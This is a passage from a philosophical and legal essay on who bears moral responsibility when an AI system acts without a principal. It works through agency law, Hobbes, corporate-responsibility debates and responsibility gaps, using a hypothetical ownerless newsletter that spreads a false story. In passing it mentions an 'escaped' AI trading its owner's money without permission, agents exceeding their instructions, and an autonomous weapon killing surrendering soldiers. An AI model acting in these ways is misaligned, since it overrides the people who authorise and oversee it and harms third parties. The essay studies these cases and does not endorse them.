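# Who is morally responsible when an AI system acts on no one's behalf

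## What it means for a machine to act for no one

When an AI system causes harm, people usually look for the person or organisation that was using it. Most AI systems have such a user, such as a bank that runs a program to screen loans or a traveller who tells a program to book a flight. Philosophers and lawyers now also ask who is morally responsible when there is no user and the system acts without anyone's order. Some hold that no one is to blame in such cases, others that some human always is, and others that the system itself could be. Companies are the obvious comparison, since a company can also do things that no single person decided on. But a company acts only through people, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much that difference matters.

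*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Someone builds an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. After the owner dies, the system keeps running for years and then harms someone.

They don't specify what the system sells or what harm it does. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a newsletter business that would fit. A program collects articles from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to subscribers and takes the payments. An online form signs up new customers, and the program can adjust its choice of stories to what readers open and share. Once the program is running, none of this requires a person. In principle, managing the money wouldn't either, because a bank could allow transactions by whoever presents the right passcode, whether or not the account is in a person's name.

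Suppose the dead owner's system is a newsletter of this kind, and it sends its subscribers a false story that a restaurant poisoned its customers. The restaurant closes, and the woman who ran it wants to know who did this to her.

### Principals, representatives, developers and operators

Unlike the newsletter, an estate agent has a principal, a person on whose behalf he acts and whose instructions he should follow. When a woman engages him to sell her house, she is his principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of US law, describes a relationship in which she agrees that he will act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees to do so. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a definition from a US federal appeals court, also depends on her control, or right to control, over how he does the work. A neighbour who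 mows her lawn unasked may help the sale, but benefiting her is not enough to make him her agent.

If the seller has also given her estate agent the power to accept an offer, he is her representative, so when he accepts one, she has agreed to sell. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this as a power to affect the principal's legal relations. An agent who may only find buyers and show them round also works for her, but he cannot commit her to a sale.

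With software, two further roles matter. The developer built or trained the system, and the operator set it running and can change or stop it. If the seller's estate agency uses an AI system to answer enquiries about her house, the firm that trained the language model is the developer, the agency is the operator and the seller is the principal. In the newsletter business, one man was both principal and operator, and he may also have written some of the code. Leibo and colleagues point out that volunteers around the world may contribute to the open-source code such a system is built on, which makes even the developer hard to identify.

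The word "agent" causes a good deal of confusion here because lawyers and engineers use it differently. In law, an agent is by definition somebody's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses artificial intelligence to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This definition doesn't require the system to act for anybody, so a software agent with no client is still an agent in the engineers' sense, though not in the legal one.

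A principal is best defined as whoever the system acts for and takes instructions from, leaving who should take the blame as a separate question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines the principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and adds that the agent's actions are ultimately attributed to that party. The addition is sensible in a guide to governing AI agents that deal with one another across organisational boundaries, but here it would assume an answer to the moral question in dispute, which is whether anyone should answer for the newsletter.

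### Three ways of lacking a principal

**The system has outlived or lost its principal.** Suppose the woman selling her house dies before the sale. Under the American Law Institute's rules, her death ends the estate agent's authority only once he has notice of it. If he shows a couple round the next morning without having heard, he is still acting for her. If he carries on after hearing of her death, he is acting for nobody, unless her heirs take him on.

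The newsletter never reaches such a moment, because no one tells it anything and no heir knows that it exists. It keeps following its dead owner's instructions, but it no longer acts on his behalf. He cannot correct it, withdraw an instruction or switch it off, and that control was half of what made him its principal. An executor also carries out a dead person's instructions, but beneficiaries and courts can call an executor to account, and an executor can notice that circumstances have changed.

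A system may also never have had a principal. Reid and colleagues mention agents that are set up from the start to act for themselves. Fagan discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which AI systems create further AI systems without any human asking for them. Fagan replies that the chain of creation always leads back to human programmers. That is true of every system so far, but a system can have a human maker without having a principal. Fagan himself allows that a program could appear a hundred years after its ancestor, when the company that wrote the ancestor has dissolved and nobody can trace the new program to an owner.

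**The system has a principal but acts outside what the principal authorised.** An estate agent who lets a client's house to friends for a weekend and pockets the rent has a principal but isn't acting for her. The American Law Institute draws a similar line for employees, who leave the scope of their employment when they pursue a course of their own that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In the newsletter's case, the owner would still be alive, but the program would have started trading shares with the subscription money without the owner's permission. Leibo and colleagues call this an "escaped" AI.

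Others can still question the owner of an escaped system, and he can apologise and perhaps shut it down. The law may even hold a principal to something she never authorised. For example, an estate agent who has no authority to sell can still bind the seller if her own words or conduct led the buyer to reasonably believe that he had it.

**The system has a principal whom nobody can identify.** A rich buyer who does not want to push up the price sends an agent to bid as though for himself. Lawyers call the buyer an undisclosed principal, and she can be liable for what the agent does. AI systems make it easier for a principal to hide. Leibo and colleagues mention anonymous shell companies and decentralised networks, and the newsletter AI Frontiers distinguishes a malicious human who covers his tracks from an AI system that never had a human principal. Avoiding tax is one motive for hiding. Cowen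 worries, in Fagan's account, that people will program an AI system to do their bidding, renounce ownership and go on enjoying its services untaxed. Someone who does that no longer owns the system, but she remains its principal as long as it does her bidding.

A system acts for no one in the strict sense only if it has outlived or lost its principal, or never had one, and no heir, buyer or new operator has taken over. The dead man's newsletter meets that test, but it would not if his daughter had found the password and left the program running for the income.

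The restaurateur cannot tell from outside whether the newsletter's owner is dead or hidden, because in either case she writes to it and nobody replies. Many writers group the two cases together for this reason. Leibo and colleagues worry about systems whose owners "do not exist or cannot be identified". The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), has a category for deployments with no identifiable developer or deployer. The term "ownerless system" is useful in a similarly broad sense, for any AI system that keeps acting although no owner or operator exists or can be found. But under this definition, some ownerless systems have a hidden owner who is alive and profits from them.

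Srinivasan (2026) observes that current liability frameworks assume both that a human authorised a specific AI system to act and that its developer can be identified. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. A system from a well-known developer may run without anyone's authorisation, and one that runs on clear orders may have a developer nobody can identify.

### What moral responsibility requires

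According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person or group is broadly considered morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant results that would make praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers dispute the details, but most accounts share a few conditions.

The control condition is that the person could have influenced the outcome. It makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided. The newsletter's owner met this condition while he was alive, because he could have added a rule that shut the program down if he failed to log in for a month. He no longer met it on the morning of the false story, when he could do nothing.

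The knowledge condition is that the person foresaw the harm, or should have. What a person should have foreseen changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who was experimenting with a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself. He released it on the Internet, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that people could reasonably question whether he had been negligent. Today nobody would accept that excuse. Blycha and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents in law. They argue that after the published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer knows or ought to know that such harm can happen, even if its particular form is a surprise. If they are right, someone who sets up a self-funding system now has a weaker excuse than someone who did so before those cases.

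A third condition is freedom, since people are not to blame for what others forced them to do. This condition is seldom in doubt for people who build or run software, so the argument over AI is mostly about control and knowledge.

Even when the conditions are clear, "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose a visitor to the house falls through a rotten stair during a viewing. The employee showing her round knew about the stair and did not bother to warn her. He is blameworthy, which means he did wrong and deserves reproach. His manager has to answer for what happened. She owes the visitor an explanation and some assurance about the next viewing, even if she could not have prevented the fall. The firm is liable, which means it has to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, without proof that the employer was at fault. Here the three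 kinds of responsibility fall on three different parties, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these notions overlap.

If there is money in the newsletter's account, a court could in principle take it. Leibo and colleagues propose proceeding against an ownerless system in the way that maritime courts proceed against a ship. The restaurateur would then have compensation, but no explanation from anyone and nobody to blame, and she might reasonably think that something was still missing.

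### Four complaints that sound alike

People who say "nobody is responsible" for what an AI system did may mean any of four things. The false story about the restaurant can illustrate each of them if we change the history behind it.

People who say a machine acted for no one may mean that responsibility has spread over many parties until each bears only a little. For example, an AI system might publish a story only because its developer skipped a test, its owner ignored a warning and its hosting company mislaid a complaint. This diffusion of responsibility leads to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of blaming any individual for an outcome to which many contributed. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, overconfidence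 and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person. That does not make everyone innocent, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, many of those involved in such accidents could have acted differently.

Or they may mean that blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it, as when everyone took proper care and the system still produced the story in a way that no one could have foreseen or prevented. This is a responsibility gap. The idea goes back to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the less control people have over what complex computer systems do, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. If a landslide had closed the restaurant, there would be no responsibility gap, because no one would feel that someone should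 be blamed.

A third possibility is untraceability, where someone is responsible but no one can find out who. Suppose a rival ordered the story and hid behind a string of shell companies. She is as guilty as if she had signed it. According to Blycha and colleagues, the protocols AI agents now use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. However, AI Frontiers reports that investigators eventually traced the agents behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI.

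Finally, the complaint may be that people feel less responsible when they act through a machine. *An editor read the story, approved it, and felt no responsibility for it because a machine had written it.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how distance can have this effect, since a person who acts through a machine thousands of miles away may never meet those affected, and the designers of an automated decision system rarely see what it does to people. But the editor is just as responsible for the story whether or not he feels it.

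One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a complete and honest record of everything that led to the story. In the shell company case, the record would solve the problem because it would include the rival's name. In the case of the three careless parties, it would identify all three, but people could still argue about how to divide the responsibility among them. In the responsibility gap, the record would not help, because there is no fault to find. In the editor's case, it would show that the editor approved the story, whatever the editor felt.

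Leibo and colleagues do not separate the four. Under the heading of responsibility gaps, they discuss responsibility so diffuse that it has little force, owners who hide behind anonymous companies, and owners who have died. This matters little for their purpose, because they want something that a court can sanction, and a court without a defendant cannot do that, whatever the reason for the absence. The reason does matter for moral blame, since a hidden owner may be thoroughly blameworthy while a dead one may have done nothing wrong.

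A complete record of the dead man's newsletter would presumably include his name, so the difficulty is not that someone is hiding. It would also show how much other people contributed, and responsibility may be somewhat diffused among them. Whether it would reveal a responsibility gap depends on what the owner could have done while alive to make the program stop after his death, and whether he should have foreseen that it might do harm.

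## The view that companies always act through people and AI systems do not

If a publishing company had sent out the false story about the restaurant, someone there would have written it, approved it or at least pressed a button, and the restaurateur could have asked for that person's name. There was no such person when the dead man's newsletter sent the story. Some writers think this is a difference in kind, because a company can act only when a person acts on its behalf, whereas a program that is already running can act without one.

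### Hobbes on actors and authors

The idea that an artificial body needs a human to speak for it is much older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of it in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). Springborg (2007), in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives*, calls the chapter Hobbes's most extended analysis of authorisation and representation, and notes that it has no counterpart in the earlier versions of his theory.

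Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, borrows his terms from the theatre. An actor is anyone who speaks or acts for another. The author is the person who gave the actor authority, and who therefore owns what the actor says and does. Hobbes compares this authority to property. A landowner has a right over land, an author has a right to do an action, and either can license someone else to use that right. When an attorney makes an authorized agreement for a client, it binds her as firmly as if she had made it herself.

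But she owns only the actions she commissioned. If the attorney goes beyond his instructions, the agreement does not bind her. If he pretends to have authority, he binds only himself, since there is "no author but himself".

Hobbes applies this scheme to wrongdoing as well as to contracts. He holds that if an actor has promised to obey an author, and the author commands something against the law of nature (the moral rules that reason can discover without a legislator), then the author breaks that law and the actor does not. Most people today would disagree, because they think an employee who carries out a wicked order shares the blame for it.

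He then says that someone can act for a thing that cannot speak. An overseer acts for a bridge, for example, when he sees to its upkeep. The bridge could not have appointed him, because inanimate things cannot be authors, so his authority comes from whoever owns or governs the bridge. The pagan gods held land and goods in the same way, through officers whom the state appointed, and since an idol "is nothing", the authority came from the state. Children have guardians too, but unlike a bridge, a child can grow up, look back on what the guardian did and judge it reasonable.

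On Hobbes's account, a crowd of people becomes a single person when one representative speaks for all of them with the consent of each. Their unity lies in the representative, and every member is an author of what the representative does, within the limits they set. So in a Hobbesian group, some people give authority and others use it. People also give and use the authority to act for the bridge, although the bridge itself does neither.

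Hobbes did not discuss machines that act, so any application of his scheme to AI is an inference. In his examples, a human speaks for an inanimate thing. In the newsletter case, a program produces the words and the person who might own them is missing. The program's owner did authorise it once, but presumably to send out accurate news, and an author owns only what he commissioned. Hobbes holds the actor responsible for anything beyond the commission, but here the actor is a program, which by his own rule cannot be an author. His scheme would therefore leave the restaurateur with nobody to hold responsible.

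One could resist this result by denying that the newsletter is an actor. Perhaps it is more like a trap that a man sets before he dies, in which case the harm is something he did. Hobbes's terms do not determine which description is right.

### Officeholders from the universitas to the river

Rajagopalan also argues from history, in the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, that the law has given legal personality to nonhuman things for two thousand years and has always worked through human officeholders. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or a guild that could hold property as a unit), the corporation, the Hindu idol, the waqf and the river. A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law in which a founder permanently dedicates property to a religious or charitable purpose and a manager looks after it. Rivers are a recent addition. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026)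 gives the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has a limited legal personality and human guardians to protect it.

The Hindu idol shows how much such a person can do with human help. *Deities' Rights?* (Das Acevedo, 2023) explains that a temple deity in India can own property, take on debts and go to court. One long dispute concerned Sabarimala, a temple in Kerala that barred women between the ages of ten and fifty. In the early 1990s its chief priest told the Kerala High Court that the deity, Ayyappan, had taken a vow of celibacy, and that the ban protected the vow. In 2018 a lawyer went further and told India's Supreme Court that the deity had constitutional rights. Four of the five judges declined to take up the argument. But the judges could question the lawyer who made it, and everything either court learned about Ayyappan's wishes came from a human being.

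According to Rajagopalan, legal authorities can locate, question, prosecute and replace such officeholders. The power to replace them is important because when the manager of a waqf dies, somebody else can take over the post, and the endowment need not go without a manager for long. The newsletter's owner held no post, so his death left no vacancy and nobody was responsible for finding a successor.

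In her view, AI agents invert the old design, in which an idol has legal status but cannot act. An AI agent can publish, buy and sell but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human being has the role of answering for it. Oza (2026), in *Personification in Private Law*, helps to explain why the old design works for things that have no thoughts. He argues that private law can personify a river or an idol because it can assign the exercise of legal powers. On this view, making a river a legal person is largely a matter of deciding who may take decisions in its name.

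Rajagopalan also gives a reason for wanting a human in the role: "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates" (quoted in Pearson, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*). Pearson is less sure that this will last, since a system that has to buy computing power to keep running might have reason to avoid a fine.

Blycha and colleagues describe corporate responsibility as tied to identifiable people, because a corporation acts through its board and its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. They cite Australian law, under which an officer includes anyone who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. Someone who runs a company therefore cannot avoid liability by refusing the title of director.

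This history of legal arrangements, though, supports a moral conclusion only indirectly. A court can question a river's guardians, but they are not to blame when the river floods. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the legal agency of non-human collectives as well established and their moral agency as controversial. Companies have officers, but we need evidence to know how often anyone finds and blames the right ones.

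The word "always" is also open to doubt. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that existing law might let an algorithm operate through a company beyond the effective reach of regulators. Shawn Bayern, also a legal scholar, has argued that software could control a legal entity through private arrangements, without any new statute. Argentina's government wants to permit something similar openly. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* reports that President Javier Milei sent Congress a draft companies law in late May 2026. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the "non-human corporation" that the bill would create. AI agents or robots would run it, and it could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders.

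Even this bill keeps a human answerable for the company's debts, and the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* notes that no country has yet put a comprehensive framework for such companies into effect. So Rajagopalan's generalisation holds for now. But it describes how legislators have chosen to design companies, and they could choose differently. A company run entirely by software would have more in common with the dead man's newsletter than with an ordinary firm. The distinction that matters is between things that act through people, as companies have so far, and things that don't.

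### What Bhargava and Velasquez conclude

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, base an argument about moral responsibility on this difference. They are responding to writers who draw conclusions about robots from how we treat companies. One of them, Gabriel Hallevy, argued that because criminal law already punishes corporations, which are abstract entities, it would be unreasonable not to punish AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better than corporations do.

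Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that corporate moral responsibility is not a model for the moral responsibility of AI systems. They leave open whether an AI system could ever be morally responsible, and even suggest that it may be easier to argue for this directly than by analogy with companies. They also do not say that programmers are to blame for everything their programs do. They accept that companies are a precedent for treating a robot as a legal person, but they think the precedent proves very little, because the law can declare anything responsible and once attributed crimes to pigs, rats and beetles.

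Their argument starts from two facts that, they say, neither side in the debate over corporate blame disputes: a company consists of people, and it acts only through them. They infer that a company changes when its people change. People also create AI systems, but an AI system does not consist of people and, once programmed, can carry on without them. They argue that the usual reasons for and against blaming companies therefore have no bearing on AI systems, because nearly all of those reasons concern the people inside the company.

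### The programmer who reforms

Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a system that approves mortgages. A racist programmer writes it, and it turns down applicants in a racist pattern. If he later gives up his racist beliefs, the system still turns down the same kinds of applicants. But if all the members of a group that acts in racist ways gave up their racist beliefs, Bhargava and Velasquez say, the group would become a fundamentally different one and would not continue as before, because its members would begin to remove its racist policies and traditions. Unlike a company, which can act only through its members, the system no longer needs its programmer as a "puppeteer".

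The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets one reformed programmer against a whole company of reformed members. If only the person who wrote a bank's lending manual reformed, the clerks would go on applying it. And if everyone with access to the mortgage system reformed, they could rewrite it or switch it off.

The example also assumes that people with good intentions will recognise a bad policy. Suppose the manual tells clerks to refuse loans in certain postcodes but does not explain that somebody chose those postcodes for racial reasons. Clerks who are not racist could apply that rule for years. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, points out that a corporation persists even if every part of it is replaced. That point is about legal identity, but a corporation's habits can also outlast the people in it. A bank might replace its entire staff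 over thirty years and still refuse loans in the same postcodes.

The bank still needs a clerk to apply its manual when it refuses the next applicant, and the clerk may notice that the applicant is creditworthy and ask why the rule exists. The bank can do without any particular clerk, but not without all of them at once. The mortgage system can refuse the next thousand applicants overnight without anyone having the chance to ask about the rule. In the newsletter's case, no one has that chance at all, because the only person who could have made a difference by changing their mind is dead.

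This chance matters little if the clerk has ninety seconds for each file and will lose his job for arguing. The view also has difficulty with mortgage systems, because they usually belong to banks, which are companies. When a bank hands its lending decisions to software, people still choose to run the software, but no person makes the individual refusals. The more decisions companies hand over in this way, the less it means to say that they act only through people.

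### No fixed amount of blame

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that groups can be responsible agents, gives several reasons for blaming companies as well as the people in them. One is that individuals often cannot know how their own contributions will affect what the company does. Blaming only the individuals would therefore leave some of the responsibility for what the company does unassigned, and blaming the company accounts for the rest.

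Bhargava and Velasquez think this is confused. They say that only agents, not actions, are responsible, and that a bad event does not create a quantity of responsibility that must be assigned to someone. Whether anyone was responsible is always a further question. They are discussing companies, but the point seems to apply equally to the restaurant, whose closure does not by itself show that the dead owner, the developer or the program must be to blame. They can still accept that the restaurateur's case may contain a responsibility gap, because blame can seem called for even if no fixed amount of it is missing.

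Pettit also worries that if we never blame companies, people will set them up to do harm and escape blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who sets up a company for that purpose is already to blame for setting it up. By the same reasoning, a man who launched an ownerless AI system to ruin his rivals would be to blame for launching it, even though it now runs without him.

Pettit's third reason is practical. Blaming the company gives its shareholders an incentive to watch the board more closely. Bhargava and Velasquez reply by citing John Hasnas, who grants that collective punishment works but objects that it is unjust to those who took no part in the wrong. They add that an AI system has no shareholders or other human members who would be moved to act if it were punished. Criticising the system may lead its maker to improve the design, but that is different from holding the system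 responsible.

They find that the standard objections to blaming companies don't apply to AI systems either. A fine on a company may hurt its cleaners, who did nothing wrong, but an AI system contains no people who could be hurt this way. Punishing a company may let the managers who acted through it go unpunished, but nobody acted through the AI system. We might also sacrifice an employee for the good of the firm, but there is no similar worry about sacrificing a computer chip for the good of the whole machine.

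Even if no people are inside an AI system, people may still be involved with it, so this part of the argument moves too quickly. Bhargava and Velasquez say that humans do not operate AI agents in any meaningful sense. That is true of the newsletter after its owner's death, but most AI systems still have an operator. Innocent people may also depend on these systems. If a hospital switched off its scheduling program as a punishment, patients would suffer, although none of them is part of the program.

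### Whether control by its members excuses a company

Bhargava and Velasquez also make the stronger claim that even if companies had beliefs and intentions of their own, we would hardly ever be justified in blaming one.

They first consider a case in which some of the people who carried out the wrong are to blame for it. They argue that the company then has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do. They compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she cannot help committing a crime. On their view, neither has the control that blame requires.

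An obvious reply to this comparison is that the neuroscientist interferes with the woman from outside, whereas a company consists of its members. A thief cannot plead that her brain made her steal, because the activity of her brain is how she made up her mind, and a defender of group agency can say that a board's deliberations are how the company makes up its mind. Bhargava and Velasquez come close to conceding this a few pages later, when they consider whether a company might be to blame because it ordered a member to do wrong. They object that it makes no sense to talk of an order when the people receiving it are also giving it. But if the members are so much a part of the company that it cannot order them to act, then for the same reason they cannot force it to act.

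Bhargava and Velasquez's argument is stronger where no member of the company is to blame. Defenders of group agency are tempted to hold the company itself responsible in such cases. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a company is not responsible just because it had a bad intention and one of its blameless members brought about the result. The intention has to produce the act, and in the right way. They give the example of a Mafia boss who means to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the rival dead. The boss intended to bring about this death and the toddler is not to blame, but the boss did not commit the murder, because his intention did not produce the shooting.

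Defenders answer by drawing on what philosophers call the discursive dilemma, in which a group votes on the reasons for a conclusion and reaches one that does not match what its members think. Suppose three partners in an estate agency must decide whether to keep showing a house with a worn staircase. Their rule is to go ahead if the stair will hold, the handrail is firm and the warning sign is clear, and they vote on each point separately.

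| | Stair will hold | Handrail is firm | Sign is clear | Safe to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the firm goes ahead, although every partner thinks it shouldn't. It would be odd to say that the partners forced this decision on the firm, since none of them wanted it. The firm's judgement also leads to the viewing in the ordinary way, because the office manager counts the votes and shows the house as a result. Unlike the case of the toddler and the gun, this doesn't depend on luck.

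Bhargava and Velasquez could reply that the partners are to blame. If Ann sees the result, she knows the firm is about to do something she thinks is dangerous, and she ought to object. The example works only if the partners send in their votes without ever seeing the total, and if the manager has no reason to doubt the result. Even then, somebody designed the procedure. Real companies may seldom meet these conditions.

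They also challenge defenders of group agency to explain how a company could have an excuse. Any agent that can be to blame must be able to have one, and they think current theories leave no room for companies to do so. Suppose a foreign government planted a saboteur inside the oil company BP, and he caused a spill. BP would not be to blame, but they doubt that defenders can explain why. A defender could reply that the saboteur's act did not come out of BP's own way of making decisions, just as an estate agent who lets a client's house to his own friends is not acting for the client.

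Bhargava and Velasquez consider a group that does wrong because kidnappers are holding one of its members hostage. They grant that the group has an excuse, but object that its members share the intention behind the act, so the case does not show that the group has a mind of its own. They ask for an example in which a group has both an excuse and attitudes that are not simply those of its members, and say they cannot easily think of one.

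The three partners can supply one. Suppose a surveyor's forged safety certificate led Ann and Ben to vote that the stair would hold, and a visitor then fell through it. The firm acted on the judgement that the viewing was safe, which no partner shared, and it has the excuse that a forger deceived it. Although the forger did so by deceiving Ann and Ben, they need no excuse for that judgement, because neither of them thought the viewing safe.

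The claim that companies are nearly always excused is the weakest part of the case. The difference between companies and AI systems doesn't depend on it, since someone can believe that companies are sometimes to blame and still hold that they act only through people. The excuse may apply better to AI systems than to companies, because a neuroscientist who alters a brain and then leaves the room is far more like a programmer than like a board of directors. Bhargava and Velasquez say that an AI system avoids this problem because it no longer needs its programmer to act, but the same is true of the neuroscientist's victim once she has left.

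## The view that no one is to blame

If companies are a poor guide to blame for what an AI system does, we can look at the people who made or ran the system. Several philosophers have done this and concluded that, for some machines, neither these people nor the machine is to blame. They were thinking of machines that somebody is using. The newsletter has no user, and it is not obvious that this makes any difference to blame, though it seems to make the restaurateur's case even harder.

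### The argument in steps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, discusses machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, discusses weapons that choose their own targets. Combined, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and she lacks that control if she cannot predict how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it runs, so its makers and users cannot predict or control everything it does.
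3. Therefore, its makers and users are not to blame for some of the things it does.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no one else who could be to blame.
6. Therefore, no one is to blame for some of the things it does.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the operating manual determines who is in control. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

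A machine that learns can behave in ways its manual does not describe. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. If there is a conference on the 34th floor for a week, the lift should learn to wait there, and to stop doing so when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it cannot improve without making mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually find the shortest overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

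Inspecting the software might not have helped. Older AI programs stored knowledge as explicit rules, which a person could read and correct. A neural network spreads what it has learned across the strengths of its connections, and Matthias says that people can only discover what that is by testing the network.

One of his other examples supports the argument less well. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. That may be right, but the programmer knew there would be false alarms and chose them over missed cancers. If he is not to blame, it is because he made a reasonable choice, and his lack of control matters little.

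Matthias also accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame, and that this is not puzzling. In his example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. No one is at fault, and society bears the cost. Like a landslide, the accident leaves no responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between leading theories of responsibility and strong intuitions about a case, so the intuitions may be what is wrong. A committee's vote might also produce such a mismatch, with no machine involved.

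### Sparrow's search for someone to put on trial

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead.

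Sparrow rules out the programmers because he thinks that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, so the more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers are responsible for what it does. He also objects to blaming the officer who sent the weapon, because officers would then sometimes be entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He rules out the machine because nobody can punish it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the critics who say that computers cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

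Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, and that killing people without accepting this responsibility treats them "like vermin". He also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents, but concludes that armies should not use weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

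Sparrow's reason for excusing the programmers is hard to reconcile with his refusal to blame the machine. He says that autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand, so a weapon autonomous enough to excuse its programmers should itself be responsible. He partly accepts this, since he expects even very advanced AI systems to fall in a "grey area" between determined systems and full moral agents. But if the weapon is in a grey area, we might expect its programmers to be partly responsible for what it does. Matthias avoids this difficulty because his argument only requires the machine to be unpredictable, and a lift can be unpredictable without having any goals of its own.

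### Nissenbaum's barriers and the four kinds of gap

It was hard to assign blame for computer failures long before people worried about learning machines. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) lists as many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

The two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 illustrate the problem of many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and lack of training. Bugs are a barrier to accountability when people regard them as normal. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she missed the sign that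 it was about to overdose a patient. A bank clerk uses the computer as a scapegoat when he tells a customer that "the system" refused her loan. A software company has ownership without liability if it claims every right over its program but makes its customers accept all the losses the program causes.

Someone may still be to blame despite these barriers. The bank chose its loan program, for example, and the clerk's excuse merely draws attention away from that choice.

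*Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four. Matthias's problem is a culpability gap, in which no human can fairly be blamed for what happened, as with the lift. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to others. For example, a doctor who follows a program's advice may be unable to tell her patient why she chose the treatment. A public accountability gap arises when public officials can't explain their decisions to citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judges in several US states who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. An active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or don't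 act on it. For example, an engineer might tune a newsletter to get more clicks without asking whether its stories are true.

One of these gaps can exist without the other. A judge who relies on a score she doesn't understand may be fully to blame for doing so, which leaves a public accountability gap but no culpability gap. There could also be only a culpability gap, if a blameless lift manufacturer sent someone to explain to the executive how the lift learns and to apologise for the wait.

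### What a missing principal takes away

The lift belongs to somebody who wants people to move around the building, and the weapon belongs to an army. Matthias and Sparrow ask whether these users are to blame, but they assume that there are users. That assumption fails for the "machines without principals" that the legal scholar David Vladeck has written about.

Two versions of the newsletter case show what difference a principal makes. In both, the newsletter sends out the false story, and the program has learned to choose stories in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

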